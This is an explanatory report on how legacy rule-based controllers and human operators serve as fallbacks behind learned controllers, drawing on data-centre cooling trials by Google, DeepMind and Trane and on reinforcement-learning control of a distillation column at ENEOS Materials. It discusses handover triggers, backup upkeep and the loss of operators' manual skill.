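# Legacy Controllers and Human Operators as Fallbacks for Learned Control

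## Controllers, learned agents and what a fallback is

A learned controller makes its choices using a model trained on data or by trial and error, whereas an ordinary controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers have run the cooling plants of large buildings and parts of chemical plants, and power grid operators have begun to work with learned tools. When owners install a learned controller, they usually keep their operators and leave the legacy controller in place. The legacy controller is the rule-based or classical one that ran the plant before. The fallback is whatever takes over normal operation when the learned controller goes off, whether that is a legacy controller, a person or both.

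The fallback almost certainly works on the day engineers switch on a learned controller, because it was running the plant the day before. It is much harder to know whether the fallback still works three years later. Understanding that question requires some vocabulary from control engineering.

### One cooling loop

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay near their targets. A chiller, for example, is the refrigeration machine that makes cold water for a large building. The water absorbs heat from the air in the rooms and returns warmer to the chiller, which cools it again. The target temperature for the water leaving the chiller, say 42°F (about 5.6°C), is the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual temperature, a controller compares the measurement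 with the setpoint and computes a command, and an actuator, here the compressor's drive, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats. If a lecture hall fills up and the water comes back warmer, the loop corrects for the extra heat without anyone having to predict it.

The standard controller for a loop like this is the PID controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change:

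u = K × ( e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d × de/dt )

Here u is the command, e is the error (for cooling, measured temperature minus setpoint), and K, Tᵢ and T_d are numbers that an engineer tunes to the equipment. Skogestad's review describes how the three terms came into use. Early continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. The first automatic controllers switched on and off, which made the process oscillate. Proportional control was smoother but left a lasting offset. The proportional term is zero when the water is at its setpoint, so a heavier load leaves the water slightly too warm for as long as the load lasts. Operators corrected this offset by hand until the integral term automated the correction. Derivative action came last, and process plants rarely use it. The integral term accumulates past error, which causes trouble when control passes from one controller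 to another.

### The layers of a plant

A PID loop holds a setpoint but does not choose it. A large building may have several chillers, plus pumps and cooling towers that release the heat outdoors, and the choices made for one affect the others. Running the towers harder uses more power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. In most cooling plants, a rule set called the sequence of operations (SOO) determines which machines run and at what setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such rules as a mixture of past experience and basic physics, and notes that it is hard to write a set that comes close to optimal in all weather and at all loads.

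Chemical plants and refineries often have advanced process control (APC) in the same position. A PID controller handles one variable. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* explains that APC considers a set of variables and how each relates to the performance of the whole unit. Its best-known form is model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan good control moves. Refineries and petrochemical plants had widely adopted it by the end of the 1980s. Elsewhere, according to Skogestad, the main tool is still advanced regulatory control, which is simpler and combines PID loops with elements such as ratios and overrides.

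An upper control layer sends setpoints to the faster layer below it. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the upper layer should be four to ten times slower than the lower one. If the lower loop responds as a first-order system with time constant τ, it covers 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new setpoint in time t, which is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. By then the upper layer can change the setpoint again without the two layers interfering with each other. The difference in speed also matters for fallbacks, because if the upper layer stops sending setpoints, the PID loops can keep holding the last ones they received, and those values usually remain suitable for some time.

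In a process plant, the PID loops and the supervisory layer often run in one distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that also handles the alarms and the operators' screens. The smaller equivalent in a building is the building management system. Operators use the screens to monitor the process, change setpoints and, when necessary, put a loop in manual and move the valve themselves. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) notes that operators in the chemical, petrochemical and refining industries mostly supervise the process rather than control it directly.

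Safety interlocks are distinct from controllers and fallbacks. An interlock is an independent automatic device that stops or isolates equipment at a dangerous limit, whoever is in control. According to the 2023 guide to securing industrial systems from NIST, the US standards institute, an interlock usually consists of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves, and is often kept separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure there does not disable the protection.

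### Where a learned controller sits

Most learned controllers sit near the top of this stack and choose setpoints for the existing controllers to hold. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, the learned controller took in about 50 measurements every five minutes and returned 12 values, which included both setpoints and on/off choices. The building management system ran its own safety checks on these values and could alter them before they reached the equipment. The engineers had also modified that system so it could switch between the learned controller and the original rules.

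*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a similar position for a very different kind of model, a language model in charge of a simulated chemical plant during upsets. The model may not operate valves directly, but it may move nine setpoints within limits, turn on control loops that engineers designed beforehand, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown.

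Fewer learned controllers move valves directly. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes (2023)* describes learned components that supply a feedback law in place of a model predictive controller, and at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, a learned controller worked the valves of a distillation column that people had operated by hand. When a controller like this switches off, nothing is controlling the valve and a control loop or a person has to take over at once, whereas a learned controller that only chooses setpoints leaves working PID loops beneath it.

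Learned systems also differ in who carries out their choices. In advisory mode, the system makes recommendations and a person decides and acts. In closed-loop mode, the system's outputs go to the plant without a person approving each one. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any feedback loop, including the chiller's, but here it always refers to the absence of human approval.) The wording in papers can be misleading. Luo and colleagues write of "recommendations", but the building management system accepted them automatically, so the cooling plants ran in closed-loop mode.

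CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, makes much the same distinction between passive and active systems. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Advisory mode keeps a person involved, but it is an imperfect way to maintain their skills because approving good recommendations gives them little practice at controlling the process themselves.

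### Keeping the plant running, or stopping it

Fallbacks and interlocks both act when something has gone wrong, so they are easy to confuse. A fallback keeps the plant running by other means, while an interlock stops all or part of it. A plant with excellent interlocks but no working fallback may be quite safe and still shut down every time the learned controller fails.

Automatic shutdown is an adequate fallback for some plants, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends it where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight, Bainbridge's example, does not have that option. A power grid is in a similar position because its customers need electricity while the operators fix the fault. Continuous chemical processes fall in between. They can stop, but NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and Alhazmi notes that an emergency shutdown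 puts the equipment at risk as well as ending production.

Operators also can't always freeze the controls while they think. Alhazmi's study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated benchmark plant with a heat-producing reactor and a recycle stream. The plant is unstable without active control, so it drifts away from its operating point if the valves are held still. Whether it keeps running then depends on how much control remains. Alhazmi compared the basic PID loops alone with the full set of advanced regulatory controls on the same disturbances. In five scenarios, the basic loops kept the plant running for the full 48 hours. In five others, they let the reactor pressure reach the interlock limit of 3,000 kPa in every run, while the full set stayed within limits.

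The language models also stabilised almost every disturbance that had caused a trip under the basic loops. If an owner switched such a model off with only the basic loops underneath, the plant would rely on the interlock in those five scenarios. The scenarios were simulated and chosen to show this gap, but the reduced controls represent an ordinary condition. Alhazmi started from them because composition analysers are often out of service in real plants and advanced loops are often in manual.

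The time available limits what a person can do as a fallback. Bainbridge argues that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. For failures between these speeds, manual actions may give operators more time if they practise them often on a realistic simulator.

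### What a fallback needs

CISA tells owners to have mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for using them. Four conditions must be met for such a return to succeed.

The fallback trigger is the condition that takes control away from the learned controller. It may be an automatic limit or an operator's judgement. Either one depends on detecting the problem, which is hard because a good controller hides faults by compensating for them. If a heat exchanger is slowly clogging, the temperature on the screen looks normal until the controller can't compensate any further. Bainbridge described this effect in 1983, and it applies to a learned controller at least as much as to a PID loop.

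The handover must also be smooth, because an incoming controller that starts from the wrong valve position or an outdated integral term can jolt a plant that is already in difficulty.

The backup must also still fit the plant, which changes over time. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up, that temperature sensors drift, and that engineers changed the software between the controller and the equipment several times during the experiments. They retrained the learned controller daily on new data. A legacy SOO is a fixed set of rules, so it would presumably fit the plant less well over time unless an engineer revised it, though they did not measure this. Engineers who can revise it may be scarce. Skogestad, citing a practitioner in the oil and petrochemical industries, warns that expertise in advanced regulatory control may be disappearing.

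People must also know which procedure applies, who has authority to switch, and how to run the plant by hand if necessary. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI.

Any of the four elements can deteriorate while the others still work. A plant may have a well-maintained SOO but an alarm that no longer fires, or skilled operators but a transfer switch that nobody has tested since commissioning. If each element works 95 times in 100 and they fail independently, all four work together only about 81 times in 100 (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real failures are not independent. The event that makes the fallback necessary may also disable it, as when one bad sensor misleads both the learned controller and the legacy controller.

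The literature on the human element is the oldest, and most of it goes back to Bainbridge's paper. Designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare, hard cases. Handling those cases takes manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both come from the daily practice that automation has removed. An experienced operator can move a process from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argues that experienced operators who have only monitored for long enough may have become inexperienced ones. Something is usually already wrong when the operator has to step in, so the job then demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.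 The paper is a five-page argument based on earlier studies of operators, and it does not measure how fast skill fades in an automated plant. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

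## Cooling plants: rule-based controllers behind a learned one

Much of the public record on fallbacks behind learned controllers comes from cooling plants, and most of the detail comes from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Falling back should be comparatively easy in these plants, because the learned controller only chooses setpoints and computers can run the old rules indefinitely.

### From recommendations to direct control

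Google's first system gave advice, and eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that it had cut cooling energy by 40% in two years of tests. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls that result the industry's best-known benchmark but gives the figure as "up to" 40%. It also warns that published savings are not always comparable and may poorly predict what another site would save.

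Operators carried out the advice by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer, but found that acting on its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then built a system that sends commands directly to the plant.

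The pressure to take operators out of the control loop came at least partly from the operators themselves. The 2018 system chooses new setpoints every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and nobody wants to enter them by hand that often. But the manual work had also kept operators in practice at running the plant, and they lost that practice under direct control.

### The control cycle and its eight safety mechanisms

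Every five minutes, the learned controller takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks running in Google's cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The controller picks the combination that minimises energy use within safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

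Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this cycle and describe most of them in a single phrase each. Some stop bad actions from reaching the plant while the learned controller keeps running it. The others are part of the fallback and help take control away from the learned controller.

| Mechanism | What it does | Part in the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the system has low confidence | None |
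| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the plant | None |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the plant in contact | Probably a trigger, if contact is lost |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety constraints | Automatic trigger |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a "neutral state" after a violation | Automatic response |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Handover |
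| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the learned controller is off | Backup controller |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the system at any time | Human trigger |

The "neutral state" is the least clear item. Gamble and Gao write that control passes to the on-site rules when operators leave AI mode, but they list the neutral state separately and do not define it. It could mean control by those rules, or it could be a set of safe setpoints that the plant holds until the rules or a person takes over. In the second case, there are two stages of fallback to maintain.

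The list covers three of the conditions from the previous section: a trigger, a smooth handover and a backup controller. It also includes operators' authority to switch. It omits upkeep, such as retuning the rules, testing the failover and checking that operators can still run the plant. A system could therefore start with all eight mechanisms and have several fail by its fifth year.

Meanwhile the learned controller was improving. Cooling efficiency was about 12% better than the historical baseline when Google launched direct control, and around 30% better nine months later. One of Google's operators, Dan Fuenffinger, told Gamble and Gao, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." He was praising the learned controller, but his remark also describes the fallback. If the learned controller uses 30% less energy for the same cooling and the rules still perform at the old baseline, going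 back to them raises energy use by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

The two controllers may also run the plant in increasingly different ways. Google first confined the learned controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A narrow range presumably keeps the plant close to conditions the rules already handled. Fuenffinger's example, colder than normal water in winter, departs somewhat from those conditions. With wider limits, the rules become more likely to take over a plant in a state they never produced themselves.

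### Are the Google and Trane systems the same kind of controller?

The 2018 announcement doesn't describe the algorithm or a fallback procedure. The later paper by Luo and colleagues describes both, but for trials that Google and DeepMind ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Its details apply to Google's own data centres only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

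Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, here for using less energy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the Trane trials as a field case, but would count Google's data centres only if a public primary source showed that they use reinforcement learning and not predictive control. There is some basis for this doubt, since the 2018 announcement never uses the term "reinforcement learning" and describes networks that predict energy use. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues), also from Google, describes DeepMind's earlier work as a predictive model of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use.

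Luo and colleagues, however, state that their core reinforcement learning algorithm is "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers", citing the 2018 announcement. This is a public statement from the companies that built both systems, so it seems to deserve some weight, although "similar" does not specify what the algorithms share. Rawat's survey isn't entirely consistent either, since it says the Trane trials build on earlier reinforcement learning for Google's data centres.

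Part of the disagreement is probably about names. The Trane algorithm also predicts energy use and searches for the action with the best prediction, so it is close to the border between the two categories. The label makes little difference to the fallback, because both systems choose setpoints using a model trained on data and both return control to rules.

The more important practical differences are in equipment and demand. The Trane controller ran several chillers and chose how many pumps to run, which the earlier Google system did not. Demand in a commercial building varies with occupancy, while demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady. A fallback in a Trane building therefore has more equipment to take over and less time before conditions change.

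### What the Trane controller did

The trials took place at a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At one site, the controller had 12 outputs, including a water temperature for each of three chillers, the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run, and the flow of water to the towers.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F, and the controller can always satisfy it by not choosing anything higher. A sensor constraint might require the water supplied to the building to stay at or below 45°F. Weather and demand also affect that temperature, so the controller can only predict whether it will stay within the limit.

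In each cycle, the controller generated up to about 100,000 candidate actions that met the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on the 24 constrained readings. The ten had the same structure but different starting weights, and they received the training data in different orders, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. For a reading with an upper limit u, the controller kept a candidate only if

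μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α was set to 1. Suppose the average prediction is 44.5°F against a limit of 45°F. The candidate passes if the networks nearly agree (with σ = 0.3, the sum is 44.8) and fails if they don't (with σ = 0.8, it is 45.3). From the candidates that remained, the controller usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. About one time in twenty it instead tried a promising action that it was unsure about, in order to learn from the result.

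The engineers wrote rules for one of the 12 outputs, the number of chillers, instead of using the networks, because a chiller was not supposed to start or stop more than once every two hours and the networks only looked 15 minutes ahead. The learned controller thus contained a small rule-based controller, which somebody also has to maintain.

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated control daily between the learned controller and the SOO for about three months at each site. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the SOO at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the observation constraints about as often.

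The learned controller's advantage was largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high cooling demand, the equipment ran close to its maximum, so there was less to optimise. Falling back to the rule-based controller on such a day would lose the least energy savings, but the plant would also have the least spare cooling capacity if the handover went badly.

### How control returned to the rules

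According to an appendix to the paper, the SOO runs the plant by default. The learned controller starts sending its choices when it is ready, but they have no effect until an operator flips a switch in the building management system.

Control then returned to the SOO automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Staff from the development team or from Trane could also switch the learned controller off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume.

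This arrangement is sensible. The SOO is the plant's normal state and the learned controller runs only with permission, so nobody has to start the backup in an emergency. The learned controller loses control easily and, at least after a manual switch-off, regains it only when someone deliberately restores it.

The appendix does not make clear whether an automatic return also required someone to flip the switch. If the learned controller could resume on its own, an intermittent constraint conflict might switch the plant back and forth between two controllers that run it differently. If it could not, a momentary bug would leave the plant on the SOO until somebody noticed, which could take a while in a lightly staffed building. The second failure seems safer, and it would also exercise the SOO.

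The constraint trigger has its own weakness, because the SOO broke some of the same constraints. Luo and colleagues found that some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and they worked with Trane to correct them. Before a limit was corrected, the trigger could switch the plant from one controller that was violating it to another that would violate it too. The building management system's safety checks would still apply, but the fallback would not have fixed the violation that triggered it.

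The empty-action trigger fired in practice. Facility managers had never had to write their limits down so rigorously, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action. The engineers discovered this when the controller produced no action during some cycles. They also traced certain data faults after seeing that the plant had "kicked out" the learned controller. The paper does not report how many of these unplanned fallbacks there were, how long they lasted, or how well the SOO held the building's temperature afterwards.

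### A backup in unusually good condition

Even if those numbers were public, they would come from a backup in better condition than most owners can expect. Because control alternated daily for three months, the SOO ran for roughly 45 days at each site and took over about as many times, all in ordinary conditions with engineers watching. If a sensor fault or a software change had broken the SOO, the problem would probably have shown up within a day or two.

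Engineers had also retuned the SOO beforehand as part of making the buildings "AI ready". Luo and colleagues note that this made the comparison harder for the learned controller, and they infer that savings over an average plant would be larger. The retuning meant that the SOO on standby was better than an average plant's, which they do not discuss.

The team also regularly compared the SOO's decisions with the learned controller's. Several times, they found that the SOO had taken reasonable actions that the constraints forbade the learned controller to take. These comparisons require a working SOO and people who understand its decisions.

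A permanent deployment no longer alternates between the two controllers, so the SOO loses its daily use. The owner bought the learned controller to save energy, and every day on the SOO gives up some of that saving. Running the SOO also does little for the learned controller's training, because its decisions were so repetitive that the networks learned little from them about the effects of different actions. The engineers ended up training only on data from the learned controller, even though they had about ten times as much from the SOO. Once the trial is over, the only operational reason to run the SOO is to keep it ready.

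The retuning also becomes less effective over time. In the trials, the learned controller adjusted even to miscalibrated sensors, while the SOO kept the settings the engineers had given it. Engineers could retune the SOO every year, but neither the Trane paper nor Google's announcement describes this.

Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours of data after each handover. This was right for an energy comparison, since the previous controller's choices still affect the plant for a while, but those hours are the most interesting part of the trial for studying fallbacks. Some 45 handovers to the SOO would yield about 90 hours of data per site on how a rule-based controller performs just after taking over from another controller. The data could show how far temperatures moved and how many chillers started or stopped, and might show whether the transfer got worse when the two controllers' setpoints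 were far apart, but the paper doesn't include any of this.

There is even less evidence about the longer term. Rawat describes the Trane work as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout", and three months is too short for much to decay. Google's own controller could be a better test because it went live in 2017. If it has run almost continuously since then, the rules behind it have spent about nine years mostly on standby. Google has not published how often the rules have taken over, how they performed, or whether anyone has kept them up to date.

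### Later deployments

Google probably still uses learned cooling control in some form, but the public evidence for that is weak. In 2018, Gao told the sustainability news outlet Trellis that the system was live in multiple data centres and that Google planned to add more. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an Uptime Institute briefing, lists the system as in live use, adjusting chillers, pumps and airflow every five minutes and saving up to 30% of cooling energy. Google announced the same cycle and saving in 2018, so the briefing may rest on that announcement rather than on newer information. Google's current page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet-wide PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention the cooling controller.

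*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) notes that most data centres still use conventional methods such as PID controllers that operators tune by hand. In an Uptime Institute survey of 630 people in the industry, 73% would trust a properly trained AI system to analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 35% would trust it to control equipment (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). Common objections included the loss of control over automated functions and harm to the way staff acquire skills.

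Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned controller that has directly set the supply airflow in a pilot region since 2021. It replaced the building management system's simple formula, which calculated airflow from the servers' power draw, the air temperature in front of them and a pressure difference. During the pilot, the learned controller cut fan energy by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta trained it in a physics-based simulator to avoid experimenting on live servers.

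Meta does not describe a fallback, but it plots the learned controller's airflow over one week against the setpoint from the original system, so the old formula was at least still available for comparison. If the building management system keeps calculating that setpoint in the background, engineers can easily check whether the old logic still produces plausible values, though they would not learn how the building responds to those values.

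Meta was extending the method to its existing data centres and intended to build it into new ones at the design stage, so that they would run efficiently "from day one". The new buildings may never have a legacy controller in the usual sense. They can have backup rules, but those rules will not have been used for years before the learned controller took over, and no operator will have experience of running the building on them, so there is less reason to trust them as a fallback.

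Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for industrial cooling, is more explicit about fallbacks, though its account is a vendor's description of its own product. According to Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024), plants keep a programmed sequence of operations as the fallback for the worst case. Control returns to it after a lost connection, a cyberattack, sensor drift or a badly configured constraint, and operators have a manual kill switch. A "heartbeat" signal checks the connection continuously. This suits a cloud-based controller well, because the loss of the signal reveals a complete failure, which the controller could not report itself.

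The sensor-drift trigger is less convincing because the SOO may read the same faulty sensor. Handing control to the SOO helps only if it depends less on that measurement or uses wider safety margins.

Some of the benefits Phaidra advertises could weaken the fallback over time. It presents these controls as needing no regularly scheduled reprogramming, and it expects operators to spend less time at control screens and more on maintenance. These are reasonable selling points, but if owners take them to mean that nobody needs to revise the rules or practise running the plant, the programmed SOO will become outdated. Phaidra also expects plants to need less redundant equipment as control becomes more precise, and a coarse rule set has less room for error in a plant with fewer spare chillers.

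These questions now concern some large sites. On its website, Phaidra names the cloud company CoreWeave, the data-centre operator AirTrunk and the chip designer Nvidia among those deploying its technology. Phaidra says its current product for chiller plants still works through the existing building management or industrial control system. That system could still run the old rules.

A fallback that switches to full cooling avoids some of the upkeep. Vigilent, a US company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its fail-safes ensure full cooling if the AI controls have a problem, and that its product has never caused an outage. Full cooling wastes energy, but little in its logic can go out of date because it doesn't need to estimate the load or sequence machines efficiently. The fallback then depends mainly on whether enough fans, pumps and chillers start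 on command and whether the power supply can carry them all at once.

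## Chemical plants: manual operation behind a learned controller

At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller took over a job that conventional automation had failed to do and that operators did by hand. The fallback is therefore largely the operators' skill, which needs practice, unlike a cooling plant's old rules, which a computer can store for years. Nearly everything public about the case comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the controller.

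### The job the operators did

The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's steam use. The operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

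They could not leave the valves alone for long because a liquid level accumulates any imbalance in the flows:

A × dh/dt = F_in − F_out

Here h is the level, A is the cross-sectional area of the vessel, and F_in and F_out are the volumes of liquid entering and leaving per minute, including what boils off. If a small imbalance raised the level by 1% of its target every 15 minutes (an invented figure), the level would leave a ±5% band after 75 minutes.

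A PID controller normally handles a drifting level easily. The level in this column was harder to control because the heat supply also affected it, and rain or snow could disturb it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID control copes poorly with several outside disturbances at once, and that advanced process control (APC) struggles with rapid vaporisation, large changes in feed composition and changes in machinery. The plant's staff had tried to automate the two valves with both the distributed control system (DCS) and APC, without success.

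In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say that if things go wrong they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". Before the AI, normal DCS operation of these two valves meant that a person judged how far to open them and typed in the values. Stopping the AI therefore returns the valves to manual operation, whereas the cooling plants fall back to an automatic controller. The plant's other control loops presumably keep running when the AI stops, but none of them can take over the two valves.

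### From a simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a dynamic simulator of the plant and trained the algorithm on it.

Engineers then used past operating data to check whether the trained model's control was stable and how it responded to problems, and they repeated the check on live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, it was trained further. The operators' skill in manual control thus helped validate the model that replaced it. Later versions will need the same kind of judgement, possibly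 from people who have not run the column by hand for years.

For the next six months, the system ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency published a worked example describing the project at this stage, in which the operator judges from experience whether each output is appropriate.

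The example accompanies the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager helped draw up. The guidelines require more assurance of a learned component the less people check it. Suppose a wrong output could cause at most a very minor injury and less than 10 million yen of direct damage. On a scale of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the guidelines require level 0.1 if the AI only supplies information for a person's decision, and 0.2 if the AI decides and a person confirms. If the output goes straight to the plant, the simple table is not enough and the owner must fully assess the plant's safety systems.

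This grading seems to give no credit for an operator who only stands by to take over, which is prudent if standby skill fades. Under the guidelines, safety should depend on the learned component, interlocks, output limits and people together. At Yokkaichi, the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and fixed rules limited what the AI could do. If the operators have lost some of their skill, the result is therefore more likely to be lost production or off-specification product than an accident, which would require other protections to fail as well.

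The closed-loop trial ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the trial had involved no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption in March 2023. ENEOS Materials told a Japanese public-private council on industrial safety in a progress report, *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), that the AI control was in continuous operation and that the company had started a second project. In 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine use without model-related problems.

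This is good evidence that the learned controller works, even allowing for who supplied it, but poor evidence about the fallback, which went untested because operators never took over during the 840 hours. Yokogawa says the team planned responses to an AI system malfunction before the trial and set up an organisation to carry them out. It has not published the plans, and neither company has reported how often operators have taken back control of the valves since.

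### What falling back would cost

Yokogawa reports that the learned controller cut steam consumption and the related CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in its 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be much less than the plant's total steam use. The companies have not published the tonnages.

Returning to manual control would raise this steam use by about 67% if the operators performed as they did before the project (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). However, the baseline came from operators who did the job every day. Operators who are out of practice would probably keep a larger safety margin and use even more steam, at least at first.

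### Calls to stop the AI

A member of the production team told Yokogawa that operators called him several times during the 35-day trial to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. They have since become comfortable with letting it run.

These operators could stop the controller and, according to Control Global, were allowed to, but they still asked first. That was reasonable in a trial whose purpose was an unbroken run, and the AI was evidently doing no harm on those occasions. In a real fault, a phone call would use up some of the time available for recovery. Operators had been adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, which suggests that the column could usually run unattended for about that long, though perhaps not during a disturbance.

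The calls also show how a learned controller weakens a cue that prompts operators to take over. An experienced operator notices that something is wrong partly because the valves are in an odd position for the conditions. Once operators have learned that the AI's odd positions are often good, an odd position is much weaker evidence of a fault. They could mistake a strange valve movement caused by a faulty sensor for another good move by the AI.

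The staff think people can gain know-how by watching the AI make moves that they would never have thought of. This is probably true up to a point. Watching might teach an operator that a certain combination of valve openings saves steam on a cold day, but it gives no practice in reaching that combination and correcting the overshoot. A person may also be unable to make some of the AI's moves. One member of the team said that a human cannot operate two valves at the same time, whereas FKDPP can. In that case, an operator who takes over would first have to return the column to an older style of operation, adjusting the valves in turn.

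### The practice that disappeared

The plant's shifts no longer perform the round of adjustments due every 15 minutes, which comes to 96 rounds a day, or about 35,000 a year. Over four years that is about 140,000 rounds, less those that would have fallen during shutdowns. If four crews had shared the work equally, each would have performed nearly 9,000 fewer rounds a year.

On every round, an operator used to read the level, allow for the weather and the feed, adjust the valves, and see the result before the next round. Operators also intervened often when a disturbance hit the column. When the learned controller took over, they lost practice at both the routine work and these harder cases. The six-month advisory period preserved only part of that practice.

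Experiments in other fields give good reason to expect operators to lose some skill after such a long break. But no published study measures how well the Yokkaichi operators can run the column by hand today. They may get some practice when the column starts up after a maintenance shutdown, if they work the valves until conditions are steady enough for the AI. Neither company says who controls the valves during these startups.

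The plant can also lose the skill when experienced operators leave. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at the plant's owner, cited the retirement of experienced staff as one of the pressures on the industry when the company adopted the system. Anyone who joined the team after January 2022 may never have run the column by hand in ordinary operation. The plant's staffing figures are not public, but as an illustration, if it replaced one in twenty operators each year, about 23% of the team would be in that position after five years (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

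One of the project's aims was to reduce the need for experienced people. The 2021 worked example lists a possible cut in round-the-clock staffing among the expected effects, and in 2022 Yokogawa counted it as a safety gain that highly experienced operators no longer had to control the column at all hours. Both benefits are real while the AI runs, but the fallback consists of experienced operators, so it would help to know what staffing the plant has kept for when the AI stops.

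### An earlier model as a second fallback

The Yokkaichi staff also have a fallback that needs no manual skill. They told Yokogawa that they were building a new version of the AI model and that "if it doesn't work, we can go right back to our current model." The current version holds the column's level within about 5% of its target, and they hoped the new one would hold it within about 2%.

After a bad update, the earlier version of the controller is probably a better fallback than manual operation. It has recently run the same column, its performance doesn't decline with disuse, and it keeps most or all of the steam saving. Operators would not have to adjust the valves themselves.

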